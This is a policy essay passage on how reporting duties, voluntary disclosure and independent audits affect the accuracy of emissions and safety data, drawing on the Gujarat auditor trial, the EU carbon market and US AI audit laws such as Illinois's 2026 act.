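Outsiders can give companies more reason to disclose by grading them whether or not they volunteer. EDF's *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025) grades companies that account for 80% of world production, which must include many that have not joined OGMP 2.0. It found only seven with a credible public plan that set out where their emissions came from, how they would cut them and what that would cost.

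### The case for voluntary sharing

Voluntary sharing can start before legislators agree on what to require. Leading AI developers promised the US government that they would report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some promised the British government early access to models for safety research. Neither country had a law requiring this at the time. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller reporting system in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Some of them worked at Google DeepMind, which would have been one of the companies reporting.

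Under this proposal, developers would share test results, safety incidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and one another. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details, such as plans for training runs. A developer would receive other companies' safety information only if it contributed its own. A company that disclosed nothing would miss out on this information even if the public never noticed its silence, so the rule could persuade a company like firm 3 to take part. It would not persuade a company that valued its own secrets more than everyone else's information.

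A public request can sometimes be enough to get companies to disclose more. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had made safety commitments to the White House had published nothing about how they protected their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index described their protections, and that some did so for the first time because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so these numbers don't show how much disclosure improved overall.

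Voluntary schemes can also adapt quickly. The index's researchers replaced more than half their indicators in one edition to cover AI agents, synthetic training data and other developments, without needing new legislation. However, this change made the 2024 and 2025 scores hard to compare.

### Confidential reports in aviation

People in aviation volunteer a lot of safety information when they do not expect punishment. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and their own mistakes, including near misses that nobody else noticed. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports.

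These reports go to NASA, which cannot penalise anyone, and the FAA has agreed not to use them to punish people except in cases of accidents or crimes. Reporting also benefits pilots directly, because a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests building separate systems for learning from mistakes and for holding people accountable, because few systems do both well. People are less likely to come forward if reporting a mistake exposes them to penalties. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different groups, from dispatchers to airport employees.

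An AI version would need a different kind of protection. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it controls their licences. Engineers at AI companies have no such licence to lose and may be more afraid of being fired, as three OpenAI researchers were in October 2026. The companies may fear lawsuits as much as fines, and a regulator cannot waive another party's right to sue.

The number of reports NASA receives is a poor guide to how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary, and NASA warns against using the counts this way. The promise of leniency can distort the trend. If controllers began using software that automatically flagged aircraft at the wrong altitude, pilots would be more likely to be caught and would have more reason to report their altitude mistakes. Reports would rise even if pilots made no more of these mistakes than before. A campaign by an airline or union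 to encourage reporting could have the same effect.

Counts are more useful when someone has estimated the share of events that people report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study estimating that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other sources supplemented the main one, and air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of all reports. With 91% already reported, better reporting could raise the count by at most about 10%, so a larger increase would have to include a real rise in collisions.

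## Legal reporting duties and the independence of auditors

A legal duty to report can raise coverage, c, by including companies that would not volunteer. It improves the reporting ratio, k, much less, because a company that must report can still report the wrong number. The FTC relies on an oath for its cigarette figures, while other authorities require an outside auditor to check the figures. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat found that audits were very unreliable when companies chose and paid their own auditors, and far more accurate when they did neither. Illinois has passed the first American law requiring audits of AI developers, and it lets each developer choose and pay its auditor.

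### Gujarat's ordinary audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gas, and reports the results to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The High Court, which created the system, left plants to hire and pay their own auditors but included some safeguards. An audit team may take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm may audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and auditors who file inaccurate reports can lose their certification.

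Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost around 40,000 rupees. The low price was an early sign of trouble, since auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements and inventing the results.

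To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent technicians from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements unannounced, at the same points in each plant. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney gas, but only 41% were within it when the technicians measured. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant complying with the limit.

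Reports like these can hide the trend in emissions as well as their level. Suppose the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic metre and an auditor always writes down 140. If the plant cuts its true emissions from 300 to 200, the reported figure stays the same, because k, the ratio of reported to true emissions, rises from 0.47 to 0.70.

Only 64% to 74% of the plants in the study submitted an audit in any one year, although failing to submit could lead to closure and the loss of water and electricity. Some of the plants that didn't submit had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. However, the researchers also found signs that especially dirty plants were avoiding the ordinary audits, which would make the reported average too low.

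### The trial of independent auditors

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half of the plants for the new system, which made four changes in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
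- Technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and average under-reporting fell by about 70%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

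Plants in the new system also began to pollute less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

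The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator took its harshest actions, such as disconnecting a plant's electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

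However, the new system made pollution look worse in the audit reports. Its auditors' readings averaged 0.10 standard deviations higher than those of ordinary auditors, even though the plants were becoming cleaner. If a state introduced the reform everywhere at once, reported pollution could therefore rise while true pollution fell. A regulator can correct for this by rechecking a random sample every year, estimating k for each year and adjusting the series.

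The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because the plants received them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably helped. The changes also seem to depend on one another. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned, and they could collect the higher fee without doing more work if there were no repeat checks. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the technicians started to collude with the auditors.

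In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants, using software that gives neither auditors nor officials any say. India's national government issued rules in August 2025 that also assign auditors at random and bar them from projects in which they have an interest, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine the auditors' credibility.

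### Reported cuts that air monitors did not confirm

American plants report their releases of toxic chemicals to EPA every year under the Toxics Release Inventory, which does not require an outside audit. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with readings from EPA's air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

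A mismatch at one monitor proves little, because the monitor also picks up pollution from traffic and other plants. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore also looked for signs of invented figures, using a pattern known as Benford's law. In many sets of numbers that range from very small to very large, the share that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, 18% with 2, and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers rarely reproduce this pattern. Where the monitor readings for a chemical showed a similar decline from low to high first digits, the plants' reports should have shown it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals, did not, which suggested that plants' estimates for them were inaccurate. Rounding or crude estimation could also distort the digits, so the test does not prove fraud.

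The test can also miss serious errors. If every plant reported half its emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the numbers by a constant preserves the pattern. Plants could report half one year and 45% the next without failing the test, although this would create a false decline of 10%. Air monitors can reveal that such a decline is false, so they are a better check on the trend.

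Later evidence on lead was more encouraging. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) covers the period around a major change to the reporting rules in 2001. As with EPA's new methane rule, better reporting makes figures from before and after the change harder to compare.

Plants' own figures can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica sent a reporter to investigate an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that it was not real.

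### Whether reporting duties reduce emissions

A fall in reported emissions after a reporting duty takes effect may be real, because publicity gives companies a reason to pollute less. This is hard to test when the only evidence is the companies' own reports. If companies respond to the duty by switching to calculation methods that give lower figures, researchers will mistake the change in method for a change in emissions.

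*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) largely avoided this problem. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated in the UK have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many of their plants were already in the EU carbon market, which had published verified emissions for each plant before the duty began. The researchers traced these plants to their owners and compared companies subject to the UK rule with listed companies elsewhere in Europe.

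Emissions from the British companies' plants fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross profit margins. The size of the effect is surprising because anyone could already have added up the plants' emissions, and the duty mainly put the total where investors would see it.

The effect on the world's emissions may be smaller than 8%. The data cover only plants in Europe, so the researchers could not rule out that companies had moved some production elsewhere. A company can also lower its own emissions by paying another firm to do its most polluting work. The same law introduced other environmental reporting duties, which may have contributed to the fall.

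In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019), Jouvenot and Krueger put the effect of the same British rule at about 16%. Downar and colleagues point out that this study used companies' voluntary disclosures and estimates from private data providers. The two studies cover different companies and emissions, so the difference between 16% and 8% does not show false reporting. But the 8% estimate is more reliable because it is based on verified data.

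In the United States, the economist Sorabh Tomar found that plants cut their emissions by about 8% after they had to start reporting them to the federal program that EPA now proposes to end. Most plants had not reported before the program began, so Tomar had to estimate their earlier emissions. If those estimates were too high, some of the apparent cut would come from comparing estimated emissions with reported ones. This uncertainty weakens the support that the study gives to the British result.

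### Verification in the EU carbon market

Plants in the EU carbon market must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, so a plant that under-reports saves money. An accredited verifier has to check each yearly report before the plant submits it. The verifier examines the records and calculations, usually visits the site, and must be reasonably sure that the report contains no material error. The threshold for a material error is 5% of total emissions for most plants and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. If a plant fails to submit a satisfactory verified report, the national authority makes a conservative estimate of the plant's emissions.

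The plant chooses and pays the verifier, as in Gujarat's ordinary system. Unlike in Gujarat, national accreditation bodies regularly assess the verifiers' work and can suspend those that fall short. Carbon dioxide from fuel is also easier to check than particles in chimney gas, because a verifier can compare the report with fuel bills and meter readings long after the plant has burned the fuel. These differences make widespread fabrication less likely, although nobody seems to have tested the system with a trial like Gujarat's.

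Small errors could still affect the trend. If a plant's reports went from exactly right to 5% too low over ten years, its emissions would seem to fall about half a percentage point a year faster than they really did. Plants also save more by under-reporting when allowances cost more. Hiding 10,000 tonnes saves a plant €200,000 at €20 an allowance and €800,000 at €80, so under-reporting is most likely to grow when the price is rising.

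### Sales of antibiotics for animals

The European Medicines Agency first collected national sales figures for animal antibiotics through a voluntary project called ESVAC, before reporting became compulsory. The project's first report covered nine countries. Its last, on sales in 2022, covered 31, including every EU member. The agency measured the long-term trend using only the 25 countries that had supplied data every year. Their sales, adjusted for the size of the animal population, fell by 53% between 2011 and 2022.

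Regulation 2019/6 requires EU governments to supply these sales data, starting with the figures for 2023. All 27 member states were already reporting voluntarily, so the duty did not add any. The new system covers fewer countries than the old one because it does not include the UK and Switzerland. Its main advantage for tracking sales is that a member state can no longer choose to stop reporting.

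The regulation also requires data on drug use by species, which few countries had collected before. Sales records often don't show which animals received a drug, because many products are licensed for several species. Governments must now report use in cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys, and will have to add other farm animals, then cats and dogs. Coverage in the first data on use was uneven, so recorded use could rise simply because more vets and farmers report.

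Common rules make countries' figures easier to compare, but the switch to them made it harder to compare years. The agency divides sales by the estimated total weight of the animals, and it changed how it estimates that weight. Researchers who want a long series therefore have to recalculate the old rates, as they do when WHO revises its daily doses.

### Audit requirements in AI laws

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their procedures work.

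New York's RAISE Act originally included a similar requirement. It was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they work with third parties but does not require them to hire an auditor. According to DLA Piper (2026), independent audits are under consideration in the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that members of Congress have published as a discussion draft.

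The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an audit. Kodama and Chen explain that developers who sign it should have independent outsiders evaluate each new frontier model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already evaluated. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. These evaluators test what the model can do, not whether the company's published figures are true.

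The Illinois law lets the developer choose and pay its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient, and the law does not limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor.

| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
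|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, ordinary system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, rarely in practice |
| Gujarat, trial | Random assignment | A central pool | Technicians, who repeat 20% of readings |
| EU carbon market | The plant | The plant | National accreditation bodies |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | Nobody named in the law |

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so the auditor does not have to check whether the developer reported every critical safety incident. Even a thorough audit could therefore leave the state's yearly count of incidents unchecked. An audit could help verify data on training compute, however, because the auditor needs to know which models exceed 10^26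 operations to judge whether the developer published the right reports.

According to a comparison by Wilson Sonsini, all three state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, would be fined at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a first false statement. Under the EU AI Act, a developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information.

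The penalties in the Illinois law apply to the developer. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, but the law sets no fine for an auditor who certifies something false and no procedure for disqualifying auditors. Other laws, such as those against fraud, may still apply.

### Cost, secrecy and expertise

Audits can be worth their cost. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, although they call these numbers far from definitive. An AI audit will cost much more than measuring chimney gas, and nobody can yet put a value on the harm it prevents. Illinois limits the burden by exempting smaller companies. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting on a regular schedule would also save work and avoid giving companies a reason to rush risk assessments just before a release.

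Developers also worry that an audit report could reveal training methods to competitors or weaknesses to hackers. The Illinois law therefore allows a developer to make auditors work on its premises, forbid them to copy documents and restrict their note-taking. The developer may also remove sensitive passages before it publishes the report, though it must normally describe what it removed and why.

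These protections are reasonable, but they make the auditor's independence more important. DLA Piper points out that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. If the public and the state see only the redacted version, they have to trust the auditor about the rest. Restrictions on notes and copies also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The state could reduce this problem by sending a second team to the developer's premises to repeat a random sample of the checks, under the same confidentiality rules.

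State agencies may lack the staff to understand the reports they receive. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often have too little expertise and money to deal with national security risks from AI. They suggest sharing reports with the federal government and relying partly on outside auditors. But an agency that cannot judge a developer's report may not be able to judge an auditor's either. In Gujarat, the regulator could rely on engineering colleges that knew how to take the same measurements as the auditors and never audited the plants in the trial. Illinois would need an equivalent, perhaps a university group or a federal laboratory that does no work for AI developers.

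Few organisations can currently audit a frontier developer, which would make random assignment harder. A new auditor every year would also have to spend time learning how the developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated businesses for longer than a year. Illinois could, for example, assign an auditor for three years and pay it from a common fund. The law already requires large developers to share the agency's administrative costs, so the state could collect the auditors' fees the same way. Legislators would first have to amend the law, because it currently requires each developer to hire its own auditor.
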